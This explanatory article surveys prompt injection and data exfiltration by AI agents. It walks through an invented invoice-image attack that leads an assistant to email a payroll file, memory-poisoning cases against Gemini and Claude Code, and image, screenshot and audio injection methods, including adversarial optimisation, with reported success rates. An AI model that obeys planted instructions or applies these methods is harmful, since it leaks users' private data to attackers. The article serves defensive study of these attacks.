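# Agentic data exfiltration and multimodal prompt injection as AI incident classes

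## What the two incident classes are

Agentic data exfiltration and multimodal prompt injection are two kinds of security failure in artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Agentic data exfiltration happens when an AI agent, a program that takes actions on someone's behalf, moves private data to a party who should not have it. Multimodal prompt injection happens when an AI model follows instructions in a picture, recording or video, although neither its developer nor its user meant it to. A single attack can belong to both classes, because the injected instructions can cause an agent to send out private data.

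### Models, context and agents

A language model is a program that takes in text and generates more text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its context is everything it has available when it produces its next output. In a finished product, the context usually starts with the developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt, followed by the conversation so far and any documents, web pages or emails the software has fetched. The software developer Simon Willison explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that all of this reaches the model as one sequence of tokens. A multimodal model also takes in images, sound or video, so its context can include a scanned receipt or a voicemail.

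Untrusted content is anything in the context that an outsider could have written or altered, such as a web page, an attachment, or a comment on a shared document.

A model can only produce output on its own, so it needs tool calls to do anything else. A tool call is a request, written by the model, that the surrounding software carries out, such as fetching a page or sending an email. Many products connect models to outside tools and data through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An agent is a language model that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes a cycle in which the software acts on the model's output, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. A computer-use agent follows the same cycle, but works from screenshots and acts by clicking and typing.

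The word "agent" is still used loosely. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, gives only a working description of an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. The number of steps matters most for security. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a failure in an agent unfolds across a chain of reasoning, tool calls and stored memories, while a failure in an ordinary AI system may involve only one input and one output.

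### An invoice, from arrival to theft

In an invented example of such a chain, a bookkeeper at a small building firm uses an assistant that can read her mailbox, search the firm's shared files and send email. She receives a message that appears to come from a timber supplier, with an invoice attached as an image. The image also contains an instruction, in type too faint for a person to notice, for any assistant reading it to find the payroll file and send it to an outside address. The bookkeeper asks the assistant to process the invoice.

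The attack enters when the assistant calls a tool to open the message, which adds the picture to the context beside the bookkeeper's request. The attacker needed only her email address, not a password or any contact with the assistant.

The model's next output contains the expected ledger entry, but also a request to search the shared files for the payroll. The model has followed a line in a document as though the bookkeeper had typed it, because nothing in its design firmly separates text it should only read from instructions it should follow.

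The software runs the search. The assistant gains access to the payroll file because it works with the bookkeeper's permissions and she is allowed to open it, so the search returns the file to the assistant's context. The exit happens when the assistant makes another tool call to attach the file to an email and the mail server delivers it. The bookkeeper sees a short message saying that the invoice is in the ledger, which is true. Nothing crashes, and the assistant has permission for every tool call it makes.

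She never opened the picture herself; a routine request to the assistant was enough to trigger the attack. Security researchers call such an attack zero-click because the victim need not open or click anything the attacker sent. An exit channel is any action or automatic request through which data can leave the system. Email is the most obvious one, but Willison notes that a tool that can load an image from the web, or merely show the user a link, can also carry data out.

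Willison's "lethal trifecta" is three conditions that together expose an agent to data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. They correspond to access, entry and exit in the invoice case. The list doesn't include the model's obedience because Willison assumes that a model will sometimes follow malicious instructions. The Frontier Model Forum applies the same reasoning to a very similar attack, in which an email from an unknown sender contains hidden instructions to forward sensitive messages. It is much harder to steal data through an agent that reads mail only from trusted senders, sees only part of the inbox, or writes only to approved recipients, even if the model is just as likely to follow hidden instructions.

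### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Prompt injection is input that makes a model follow instructions its developer or user did not intend it to follow. In direct injection, the user supplies that input. In indirect injection, it arrives in content the model reads on a user's behalf, as the invoice did. According to NIST, an indirect attacker needs control over some resource the model will read, does not need to interact with the application directly, and often harms the user.

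Direct prompt injection came to light first. Preamble, an AI security start-up, reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, according to the company's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, also credits the first report to Jon Cefalu, a founder of Preamble. On 11 September Riley Goodside showed publicly that OpenAI's model GPT-3 would abandon a translation task if the text to be translated told it to ignore its directions and write something else, even when the model had been warned about such tricks. The next day Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Willison (2025) later credited a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva,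 with coining the phrase on 13 May 2022. In February 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named indirect injection and gave it its first systematic treatment in *Not what you've signed up for*, demonstrating it against Microsoft's Bing Chat and their own test applications.

That 2023 paper already contains much of the invoice attack. Greshake and colleagues described a scenario in which an assistant reads an email containing instructions, looks up personal data and sends it on, and they built an example of a prompt hidden in an image. They also classified the ways to deliver an injected prompt. An attacker can leave instructions on a web page for a search to retrieve, send them by email, or plant them in text that a user copies and pastes into a chatbot. Copied text doesn't fit neatly into either the direct or the indirect form, since the user enters words that somebody else wrote.

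Jailbreaking is different from prompt injection, though people often confuse the terms. A jailbreak targets the restrictions a developer has placed on a model's output, as when a user coaxes a model into giving advice it would normally refuse. Willison (2024) complained about the confusion in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. Maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes Willison's test, under which an attack is prompt injection only if an application has joined untrusted input to a trusted prompt.

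By that test, the invoice attack is an injection and needs no jailbreak. Sending a file to an email address is ordinary office work, so a model that reliably refuses to write malware or threats may still do it. The two techniques can be combined, however. NIST treats a jailbreak as one kind of direct attack by a user, but adds that an attacker can put jailbreaking methods inside a document so that the planted instructions replace the system prompt.

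### Where the classes overlap

Data exfiltration can happen without prompt injection, and many injections don't involve data. The table sorts four events by whether the model followed an injected instruction and whether private data leaked.

| | Private data reaches an outsider | No private data leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **Injected instruction** | A line in an invoice image makes the assistant email the payroll file to a thief | Hidden text in a CV makes a recruiter's system approve the candidate |
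| **No injected instruction** | The assistant means to send the payroll file to the firm's accountant and picks a stranger with the same surname | The assistant enters the same invoice in the ledger twice |

The CV case comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The employer interviews the wrong person but loses no records. Other injections of this sort interrupt a service or distort its answers. NIST divides the goals of indirect injection into availability, integrity and privacy. Its examples include planted instructions that forbid a chatbot to use its search tool or make it summarise a source wrongly. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, gave a similar range in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces in *Prompt injection*. It runs from mild attacks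 that bias an agent's opinion while it shops to serious ones that make the agent fetch and leak private data.

The payroll file can be misdirected without an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum counts such accidents among the risks of agents. In these cases, the user makes a harmless request, and the agent fulfils it in a way the user did not intend. This leak and the theft look the same in the outgoing mail alone, because both show a private file being sent to a stranger. An investigator can tell them apart only with a record of what the agent had read beforehand.

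The upper row of the table covers injection in any medium. If the thief had typed the instruction into the body of the email, the attack would have exfiltrated the payroll file in the same way, but it would not have been multimodal.

### Weakness, demonstration, attempt and incident

People often use the word "attack" for four different situations. A vulnerability is a weakness that somebody could exploit, whether or not anyone has. The building firm had one from the day it gave the assistant access to outside mail and confidential files and let it send email freely. If the weakness is in a particular piece of software, it may receive a CVE, a public identifier for that specific vulnerability.

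Specialists disagree about where the weakness lies. David C calls prompt injection itself a class of vulnerability, in which developers join their own instructions to untrusted content and then treat the model's response as if a robust boundary separated the two. *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* (Thacker, 2025) argues that around 95% of the time the real flaw is what the developer lets the model do after an injection succeeds. Thacker is a bug bounty hunter who has lost money over this confusion, and the 95% is a rule of thumb, but the history of repairs gives the argument some support. Willison lists seventeen cases of this kind of data theft, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot in June 2025, and reports that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which the data left. Such fixes stop the theft but leave the model as easy to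 mislead as before.

Most of those cases were demonstrations. For example, a researcher might send a doctored invoice to a test account and get back a dummy payroll file, with no real data lost. Researchers often report such work as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal under a stated test. A rate of 30% describes how one system handled one set of attacks, so it can't be used to estimate how many firms have lost data.

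An attempted attack involves a real adversary and a real target. Pustozerova and colleagues use the definition in an international security standard, which describes an attack as an attempt to expose, alter, steal or otherwise misuse an asset, so a failed attempt still counts. If a criminal sends the invoice but the model ignores the faint line, or the mail server blocks the outgoing message, the firm has had a near miss.

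An incident is an event that has occurred, but definitions differ on whether it must have led to harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose definitions many AI rules borrow, requires harm, while other definitions include near misses. A related distinction is between demonstrated attacks, which researchers have shown to be possible, and realized attacks, which have had consequences for a real party.

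A single event can fall into more than one of these categories. In September 2022 a recruitment start-up, remoteli.io, released a Twitter bot that ran on GPT-3 and replied to posts about remote work. Users soon found that they could make it say whatever they liked. One got it to recite its own instructions, and another got it to threaten to overthrow the president. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, records the episode as *Incident 352* and lists one person as allegedly harmed. The users were mostly showing off, but the bot was a live product and its posts could embarrass its owner, so the same posts were a demonstration, an attack and an incident.

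The record contains far fewer harmful cases than demonstrations. Pustozerova and colleagues find an extensive academic literature on attacks against AI but relatively few documented operational incidents. They attribute this to attackers preferring cheaper and more reliable methods, such as phishing and stolen passwords. The studies they cite for that preference date from 2023 and 2024, before most of today's agents were on sale. Incidents are also documented only if somebody notices them. The bookkeeper got the correct ledger entry she asked for, so she would have had no reason to report anything.

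## Why models obey text they were only meant to read

The software around the bookkeeper's assistant recorded where every word came from. Her request came from the chat window, and the line about the payroll came from a stranger's attachment. The model received only one long run of text with labels in it, and its training on how to treat text under each label consisted only of examples, which it had learned from imperfectly.

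### One sequence of tokens

The model receives the system prompt, the user's request and the tool results in one sequence of tokens, with no separate input for instructions. Images and audio join the same sequence after their own conversion.

To keep the parts distinct, the software inserts role markers, which are special tokens that open or close a stretch of text and label it as the system prompt, the user's message, a tool result or the model's own earlier output. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) traces them to a formatting trick. Early language models only continued text, so a model given a simple sum might reply with another sum. People began typing "User:" and "Assistant:" around their questions to make an answer the most likely continuation. Developers later replaced the typed labels with special tokens that only the software can insert, and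 added new roles as products needed them, including one for tool results.

A role marker is one more token in the sequence, and it affects the output only as much as the model has been trained to weigh it against everything else in that sequence. When a program without permission tries to open a protected file, the operating system blocks it, whatever the program contains, but nothing inside a language model performs a check like that.

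Only some of that training is deliberate. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that in ordinary conversation data, models almost always follow the instructions in a system prompt. A model trained on such data will learn to trust system and user text more than tool text, even if nobody intended this. That makes labelling errors dangerous. If the software puts an outsider's words under the user's marker, or an attacker forges something that resembles a marker, the model tends to give those words the authority that the marker carries.

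### A formal statement

The arrangement fits in one line:

y = f(s ⊕ u ⊕ d)

Here f is the model, s the system text, u the user's text, d the data the tools fetched, and y the output. The symbol ⊕ joins text end to end. An attacker who controls part of the data changes d to d′, which contains the attacker's own task. The attack succeeds if f(s ⊕ u ⊕ d′) serves that task.

This slightly extends the definition in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, USENIX Security 2024). They use two pieces, an instruction and its data, and assume that the attacker can change only the data. The attacker need not know the instruction or which model is in use. Attack methods differ only in how they build the altered data, d′. The simplest adds the attacker's task to the end of the genuine data. Others add text telling the model to disregard its earlier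 task, or a fake answer that makes that task look finished.

Liu and colleagues define success as completing the attacker's task instead of the user's. That definition is too narrow for agents, which can complete both tasks, as the bookkeeper's assistant did. An agent also runs f many times, and the result of each tool call becomes part of d for the next run. The planted line first caused the assistant to search for files. On the next run, the model's input contained both the payroll file and the instruction to send it away.

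The formula does not limit f to following instructions from s and u. Any such limit has to come from training or from software outside the model that restricts what happens to y.

### Training models to follow instructions, and to rank them

A model that only continues text makes a poor assistant, so developers train it to carry out requests. That training also exposes it to prompt injection. As Willison points out, models follow any instructions that reach them, whether from the operator or from somewhere else. The model has learned to respond to sentences phrased as requests, and an attacker can write those as easily as a legitimate user can.

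In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI compared a model that obeys text it was only meant to read to a computer on which every program runs with full privileges. To fix this, they trained the model to rank instructions by source, with the system prompt above the user and the user above anything a tool returns. The model should still follow lower-ranked instructions that are consistent with the higher ones. For example, a car dealer's chatbot should switch to Spanish when a customer asks, but it should not sell a car for a dollar on the customer's orders.

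To teach compliance, "The Instruction Hierarchy" split compound requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and placed the parts at different levels of the hierarchy. The model then learned to answer as if the whole request had come from the top level. To teach resistance, the paper trained the model to give the answer it would have given without seeing the lower-ranked instruction. For web browsing, it used a second model to plant instructions in search results and rewarded that model whenever it misled the first.

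Applying the method to GPT-3.5 Turbo improved the model's defence against system prompt extraction by 63%. Its resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreak examples. The model also began to refuse or ignore some harmless requests.

The ranking is coarse. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that developers fix the role labels during training, so models learn fewer than five levels of privilege, and it is unclear whether they could handle more. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) sets out five levels, but all data and tool outputs still share the lowest one. The label records the channel through which text arrived, not who wrote it, so the building firm's own payroll file and the stranger's invoice would carry the same label.

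### The comparison with SQL injection

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, a flaw that arises when a programmer pastes text from a web form, such as a surname, straight into a database command. An attacker can type characters that end the surname and start a new command. Parameterised queries prevent this. The programmer sends the command with an empty slot and supplies the surname separately, so the database treats whatever fills the slot only as a surname.

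Developers had beaten SQL injection by no longer treating users' input as privileged instructions. This encouraged Wallace and colleagues to think that a model with its own levels of privilege might beat prompt injection.

David C, writing for the National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection the way developers can mitigate SQL injection. A database executes instructions and stores or uses data, and a parameterised query enforces that difference for every possible input. A language model only predicts the next token. No rule of grammar shows whether "Please send the payroll file to this address" is a request the assistant should carry out or part of an email it should merely summarise. Developers can train a model to prefer instructions over data, or mark the data more clearly, but these methods add a distinction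 that the underlying technology does not have.

David C also compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its authority for someone who has less. In the payroll theft, the assistant could open a file that the thief could not. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit what a confused model can do.

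His concern is that security staff who know SQL injection well tend to assume prompt injection works the same way, and may wait for a similar patch. SQL injection peaked around 2010, more than a decade after its discovery, and websites adopted safer defaults only after years of breaches. The comparison adequately explains how prompt injection arises but is a poor guide to fixing it.

### When the user wants the agent to follow a document

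Even a perfect separation between instructions and data would not resolve every case. Suppose the bookkeeper forwards a letter from the tax office and tells the assistant to complete the steps in it. She wants the assistant to follow instructions that an outsider wrote.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that a model that never followed lower-ranked instructions would resist injection but lose much of its usefulness. In their example, a web page has a link inviting readers to click for a basketball score, and an agent looking for that score should click it. For their first version, they nevertheless assumed that any instruction found while browsing or using a tool was illegitimate.

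OpenAI adopted a similar default in its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes the 2024 wording, under which a model must treat instructions inside quoted text, attached files and tool outputs as "information rather than instructions to follow". The default can give way when the user asks, as the bookkeeper has, but she has not specified how much of her authority the letter carries. A genuine letter might require a payroll summary by return email, and a forged one might require the same summary at a different address. Both would arrive by the same channel, with the same request from her.

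*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), also from OpenAI, gives a formal version of the hierarchy that shows how much it leaves open. The procedure starts with the set of all possible responses and goes down the ranks: system, developer, user, tool. At each rank, the instructions narrow the set to the responses that satisfy them. If no response would remain, the model ignores that rank's instructions.

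Taken literally, this rule does not stop the invoice attack. "Process this invoice" doesn't rule out also sending an email, so the planted line conflicts with no higher-ranked instruction. The rule blocks the theft only if a higher-ranked instruction already forbids it, such as a line in the system prompt against sending payroll data outside the firm. Wallace and colleagues close this gap by treating unrelated instructions as illegitimate too. But this could also block legitimate steps, since a real tax letter may well contain one that the bookkeeper did not foresee and would still want done.

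OpenAI has since put more weight on judgement. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, gives every instruction a level of authority but also covers vague requests, where an agent must fill in details itself while keeping control of side effects. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, OpenAI goes further and asks models to understand people's intentions and values in situations their instructions don't address. The tax letter calls for that understanding, but relying on it makes security depend on the judgement of the model that the forger is trying to mislead.

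### Can training remove the flaw?

Specialists disagree about whether prompt injection is inherent to current models or a fault that better training will remove. Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), considers it inherent, arguing that no reliable mechanism enforces privileges within a single token sequence (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

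The best evidence on that side comes from measurements of models' internal activity. Ye and colleagues wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role markers and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the marker from that activity. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. They then tried it on a conversation about gardening. Text in the style of the model's private reasoning scored 85% as reasoning under the correct markers, 83% with every marker removed, and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as the user's.

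The same thing happened when the researchers relabelled sentences written by real users as tool results, the kind of mislabelling that matters for agents. Across four models, the sentences still scored 76% to 88% as user text. Ye and colleagues call this role confusion. Inside the model, text that sounds like a user closely resembles text that carries the user's marker, and style has more influence than the marker when the two conflict.

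This confusion also predicted whether an agent would upload a private file. In 1,000 attacks, the researchers kept the planted command the same and varied the text around it. The attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the command registered least like user text and 70% of the time when it registered most like it. They argue that today's models resist injection mainly by recognising familiar attacks, so a new phrasing can get through.

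Ye and colleagues probed models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may separate roles better. They found a deep fault in these models, but they leave open whether a different design or training method could produce a clean boundary between roles.

Guo and colleagues make the strongest case for training. They had an attacking model write instructions that conflicted with higher-ranked ones and revise them after each failure, and they trained GPT-5 Mini to resist them. They kept the tasks simple, such as keeping a PIN secret or including a particular word, so that a short program could mark the answers. Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. On an internal set of attacks against agents, including attempts to make them send malicious emails, it rose from 44% to 100%.

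Training models to guard a PIN also made them more resistant to commands planted in tool results, which look quite different. That transfer is some evidence against the view that models merely memorise attacks. The training reduced the models' ability only slightly, though users' preference scores slipped.

The perfect score, however, came from a fixed set of attacks. Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the model on the simple tasks, offering bounties for success and letting them adapt their attacks. The attackers' success rate fell from 36.2% before the model was trained to 11.7% after, and to 7.1% when a second check screened the answers. When the researchers trained another model to attack the finished one, the attacking model's success rate rose steadily.

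Another approach, described in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), adjusts stored internal values while the model is running so that higher-ranked text influences the output more and conflicting lower-ranked text influences it less. In controlled conflicts between roles, this raised compliance with the higher-ranked instruction from under 18% to as much as 92%, though the model still followed the wrong instruction in some cases. An advantage of this approach is that the software, which knows where each passage came from, supplies the ranking directly, so an outsider's wording can't change it.

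Training makes injections succeed less often, and the improvement can carry over to attacks the model hasn't seen. But none of this work yet offers the guarantee of a parameterised query, which blocks SQL injection no matter how many times an attacker tries. A firm deciding whether to give payroll access to an assistant that reads strangers' email would do better to assume, as David C does, that some injections will succeed.

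### Instructions that persist in memory

An injection normally lasts only as long as the context that contains it. But many agents keep notes between sessions about the user's preferences and past decisions, and the software loads those notes into each new context. In what security researchers call memory poisoning, an attacker gets an instruction into the notes and so doesn't need to send it again.

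With memory included, the formal statement becomes y = f(s ⊕ m ⊕ u ⊕ d), where m is the stored notes. Liu and colleagues assumed that an attacker could alter only the data. Poisoned memory breaks that assumption, because m usually sits beside the trusted text. The instruction hierarchy can then help the attacker, since the model has learned to give more weight to text in that position.

In February 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that hidden instructions in a document could plant false entries in the long-term memory of Google's Gemini. A later case, MemoryTrap, involved Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Cisco, whose researchers found MemoryTrap, explains that Claude Code kept memory files for the user and for each project, and loaded the first 200 lines of them into the system prompt.

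The attack began when a user asked the agent to do a routine task, setting up a software project from an untrusted source. The agent offered to install the packages the project needed, and the user approved. One package contained code that ran during installation and overwrote the memory files of every project on the machine. The code also changed the agent's settings so that the attacker's text would enter the context before each prompt, even after a restart.

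Unlike the invoice attack, this one did not need the model to follow a planted sentence for the poisoning to happen, because ordinary program code wrote the memory. The model's obedience mattered afterwards. Cisco's researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin every reply with a set phrase, and the agent complied each time. They then planted bad security advice. When asked where to store an API key (a secret code that gives a program access to an online service), the poisoned agent recommended a source file shared with the rest of the project and gave no warning. A developer who took that advice would have exposed the key without the agent sending anything to anyone.

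Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), an interview with Idan Habler of Cisco, adds that one poisoned memory entry can spread to other users and to the subordinate agents a main agent directs. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* argues that stored notes therefore need the same scrutiny as passwords and code.

Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt in Claude Code version 2.1.50, which kept the memory feature but took away the memories' special authority. It also told Cisco that it treats a machine's user, and any script running as that user, as fully trusted, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. An investigator who examined only the session in which the agent gave the bad advice would have found a note that appeared to be the user's own, and no suspicious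 web page or email.

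## Instructions carried by images, sound and screens

The stranger put the payroll instruction in a picture, so a text filter could not find it in the email. The model could still act on the instruction because a multimodal model converts pictures and recordings into the same kind of numbers it uses for words.

### From pixels and sound waves to vectors

A language model first turns each token of text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token, and every later calculation uses only these vectors. A separate network, called an encoder, turns pictures into vectors too, typically by cutting each picture into small squares and computing one vector for each square. LLaVA, an open model released in 2023, used an encoder with squares 14 pixels on a side, so a picture 224 pixels wide and high became 16 × 16 = 256 vectors.

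*Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) describes how LLaVA took the picture's vectors from its image encoder, multiplied them by a matrix to fit them to its language model, and joined them to the vectors for the user's question. Developers train such encoders on pictures paired with descriptions, so that a picture and a sentence about it end up with similar vectors.

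*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar path for sound. Earlier voice assistants transcribed speech and passed the transcript to a language model. Newer audio models skip the transcript. Some turn features of the sound directly into vectors. Others compare each short slice of the recording with a fixed list of reference vectors, called a codebook, and replace the slice with the number of the nearest entry, which serves as an audio token.

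The older kind of voice assistant produces a transcript that a text filter can check, but the newer kind does not. A developer can create text to check by transcribing every recording and running text recognition on every picture. This will catch instructions in clear speech or type, but it can miss type too faint for the recognition software, words that appear only after the product has resized the picture, and patterns without words that still push the model towards a particular output.

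### Written and spoken words

An attacker who writes an instruction in a picture needs a way to get the model to process the picture, but doesn't need access to the model's inner workings. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried this in 2023 on two open models, LLaVA and PandaGPT, and it failed on both. Later models read text in pictures much more reliably, which made the method practical.

This kind of attack has since worked on a product in public use. In October 2025, *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, by Chaikin and Sahib of the rival browser maker Brave, described an attack on Perplexity's AI browser, Comet. Comet's assistant lets people take a screenshot of a web page and ask questions about it. The researchers wrote instructions in faint light blue on a yellow background, where a person would be unlikely to see them. When a user took a screenshot, Comet extracted the words and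 gave them to the model without separating them from the user's question, so the attacker could direct the browser's tools.

Comet's code is not public, and Chaikin and Sahib could not tell whether a text recognition program had extracted the words. If one had, Perplexity could have run its output through a text filter.

However, a model that can read an instruction in a picture won't necessarily follow it. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Repeat-After-Me* that models may get less training in following instructions from pictures than from typed text, and so may treat written words in a picture as part of a document. They tested this on three commercial models with 100 questions about scanned documents. In one test, the system prompt contained invented personal details and a rule against revealing them. In the other, the model had a tool that it was supposed to use only if the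 user's request required it. The attacker controlled only the picture, and a tool call counted as a success only if every argument was exactly right.

Plain instructions describing what the attacker wanted rarely worked. The researchers then wrote out the answer they wanted from the model, or just its opening words if they did not know the rest, because a model that has begun an answer tends to finish it. A second model rewrote the text after each failure, for up to 50 rounds of 32 attempts.

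| Model | Tool call, plain instruction | Tool call, tuned line | Private details, plain instruction | Private details, tuned line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 47% | 0% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 47% | 0% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 85% | 0% | 99% |

The repeated attempts mattered most against the more resistant models. Without them, the method got Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 to make the tool call only 6% of the time. An attacker therefore needs many attempts, though not necessarily on the victim's system. Lines tuned against Claude Opus 4.7 worked in 20% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The line appeared in readable type at the top of the picture, so anyone who opened the file could have seen it.

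Chen, Tsai and colleagues then attacked a simulated copy of OpenClaw, an agent that runs on users' own machines, connected to the chat service Discord. OpenClaw's standing instructions include a warning not to obey outsiders. Text messages alone never got GPT-5.5 to overwrite the agent's configuration files, but they succeeded in 32% of cases with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A text message combined with a picture succeeded in 90% of cases with GPT-5.5 and 100% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers then used such a picture to make a real OpenClaw agent, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, download and run a malicious script. OpenClaw loads the altered files into its system prompt at every launch, so the attacker's text has the same lasting authority as the poisoned memories in Claude Code.

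An attacker can also inject a spoken command by playing it while the user is talking. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) mixed commands into recordings of users' requests and disguised them in ten ways, such as speeding them up, translating them or making them resemble background noise. The attack required no knowledge of the model. Across 11 models with simulated tools, the average success rate ranged from 27% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 69% for Gemini 3 Pro.

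Flash-Lite carried out only 42% of users' requests even without an attack. It may have missed the attackers' commands for the same reason, so it was not necessarily the safer model.

Commands disguised by using a foreign language succeeded 72% of the time on average, while whispered ones succeeded 6% of the time. A bystander might hear the foreign speech without realising it was a command. The user would often have had another clue, because Gemini 3 Pro completed 93% of requests in normal conditions but only 41% under attack. Liu, Li and colleagues also report that selected attacks worked on a commercial device, the Doubao AI Smartphone. Their defence separates overlapping voices and blocks a second speaker's commands, but it wrongly blocked 35% of harmless requests when an office meeting was in the background.

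### Small changes computed for one model

When written prompts failed on LLaVA and PandaGPT, Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried to make a picture whose vectors matched those of a written instruction. This also failed, because the picture encoder and the language model had learned to represent things differently. They then adjusted the pixels, or the sound, until the model produced the text they wanted.

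They set no limit on the size of the changes, but later researchers did. With a limit, the attacker's problem is:

minimise over δ: L( f(s ⊕ u ⊕ E(x + δ)), y\* )

subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

As before, f is the model, s is the system text and u is the user's text. The operator ⊕ now joins vectors as well as text. The original picture or recording is x, and E is its encoder. The attacker's change is δ, where each δᵢ is the change to one colour value or sound sample, and y\* is the output the attacker wants.

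The loss, L, measures how unlikely the model is to produce that output. For each token in y\*, it adds −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that token given the ones before it. A token with a 1% probability adds about 4.6 to the loss, and one with a 99% probability adds about 0.01.

The change is hard to notice because ε, the most any value can change, is small. If colour values run from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, a value of 120 must stay between 112 and 128.

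An attacker who has a copy of the model can calculate how a slight change to each pixel would raise or lower the loss. The attacker changes every pixel a little in the direction that lowers the loss, trims any change larger than ε, and repeats this, often thousands of times. The attacker doesn't yet know the user's question, so they optimise over a set of likely ones.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues embedded instructions in images and audio using a single graphics card. One audio clip made PandaGPT output a phishing message. One picture made LLaVA talk like a pirate in later replies, because its first reply contained the attacker's instruction and the software kept that reply in the conversation history. The user could see the instruction in the first reply, so the attack was not well hidden. These were proofs of concept, and no success rates were reported.

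In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) applied the bounded version to computer-use agents. They altered a patch covering about a seventh of the screen, in either a desktop background or a social media post. They aimed to make the agents output one of two short programs, one that filled the computer's memory and one that opened a pornographic website.

A patch optimised for one request and one screen always worked on that pair, but never on a different screen. The researchers then optimised patches across 12 requests and 12 screens. On new requests and new screens, these worked every time when the model always chose its most likely next token, and 75% to 90% of the time when it chose more randomly. They often still worked when the software that labels buttons and text on the screen was changed, but they did not work on a different model. One patch worked on the three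 versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision it was optimised for and failed on a fourth version from the same family.

That is a serious obstacle to attacking closed models, whose internal values outsiders cannot obtain. Chen, Tsai and colleagues optimised pictures on three open models at once, with no limit on how much the pictures could change, but the success rate was 0% on every commercial model they tried. The best success rate from any earlier method of this kind was 10%, for tool calls on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

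The researchers tentatively attribute this to the number of possible outputs. To fool an image classifier, an attacker only has to change its output from one label to another, among perhaps 1,000. A model that picks 10 tokens in a row from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰ possible outputs, and a tool call can fail if a single token is wrong. Small differences in how two models split up text or format a conversation may therefore be enough to make the attack fail. Still, the three open models had only three or four billion parameters each, so the experiment does not rule out transfer from larger ones.

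*AgentHijack* (2026) traces altered patches from the screenshot through to the executed command. The patches often changed the model's output, but even on the model they were trained for, many of the resulting commands failed when the agent's software tried to interpret or run them. The attacker had to train each patch for a particular model and for the rules the software used to interpret that model's output.

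Aichberger and colleagues argue that if computer-use agents became as popular as chatbots, an attack with a tiny success rate could still compromise hundreds of systems, because one picture can spread widely online. That risk is a reason to study the method early, but the evidence for attacks using pictures so far comes from laboratory tests on open models.

Attacks using optimised sound have already reached commercial services. Chen, Wang and colleagues attacked 13 audio models with 15-second recordings, shaping the changes to resemble the echo of a room. Models with codebooks were harder to optimise against, because a slight change to the sound usually leaves the nearest codebook entry the same, so the attacker cannot calculate which changes would help. The researchers therefore used a smooth approximation of the choice of entry during optimisation. They optimised each recording on 100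 user requests and tested it on 100 others.

The attack's average success rate ranged from 79% to 96% across six kinds of misbehaviour, including refusing the user's request, delivering malicious links and misusing tools. It was much less effective against SpeechGPT, probably because that model has only 1,000 audio tokens, which gives the attacker few ways to adjust the sound.

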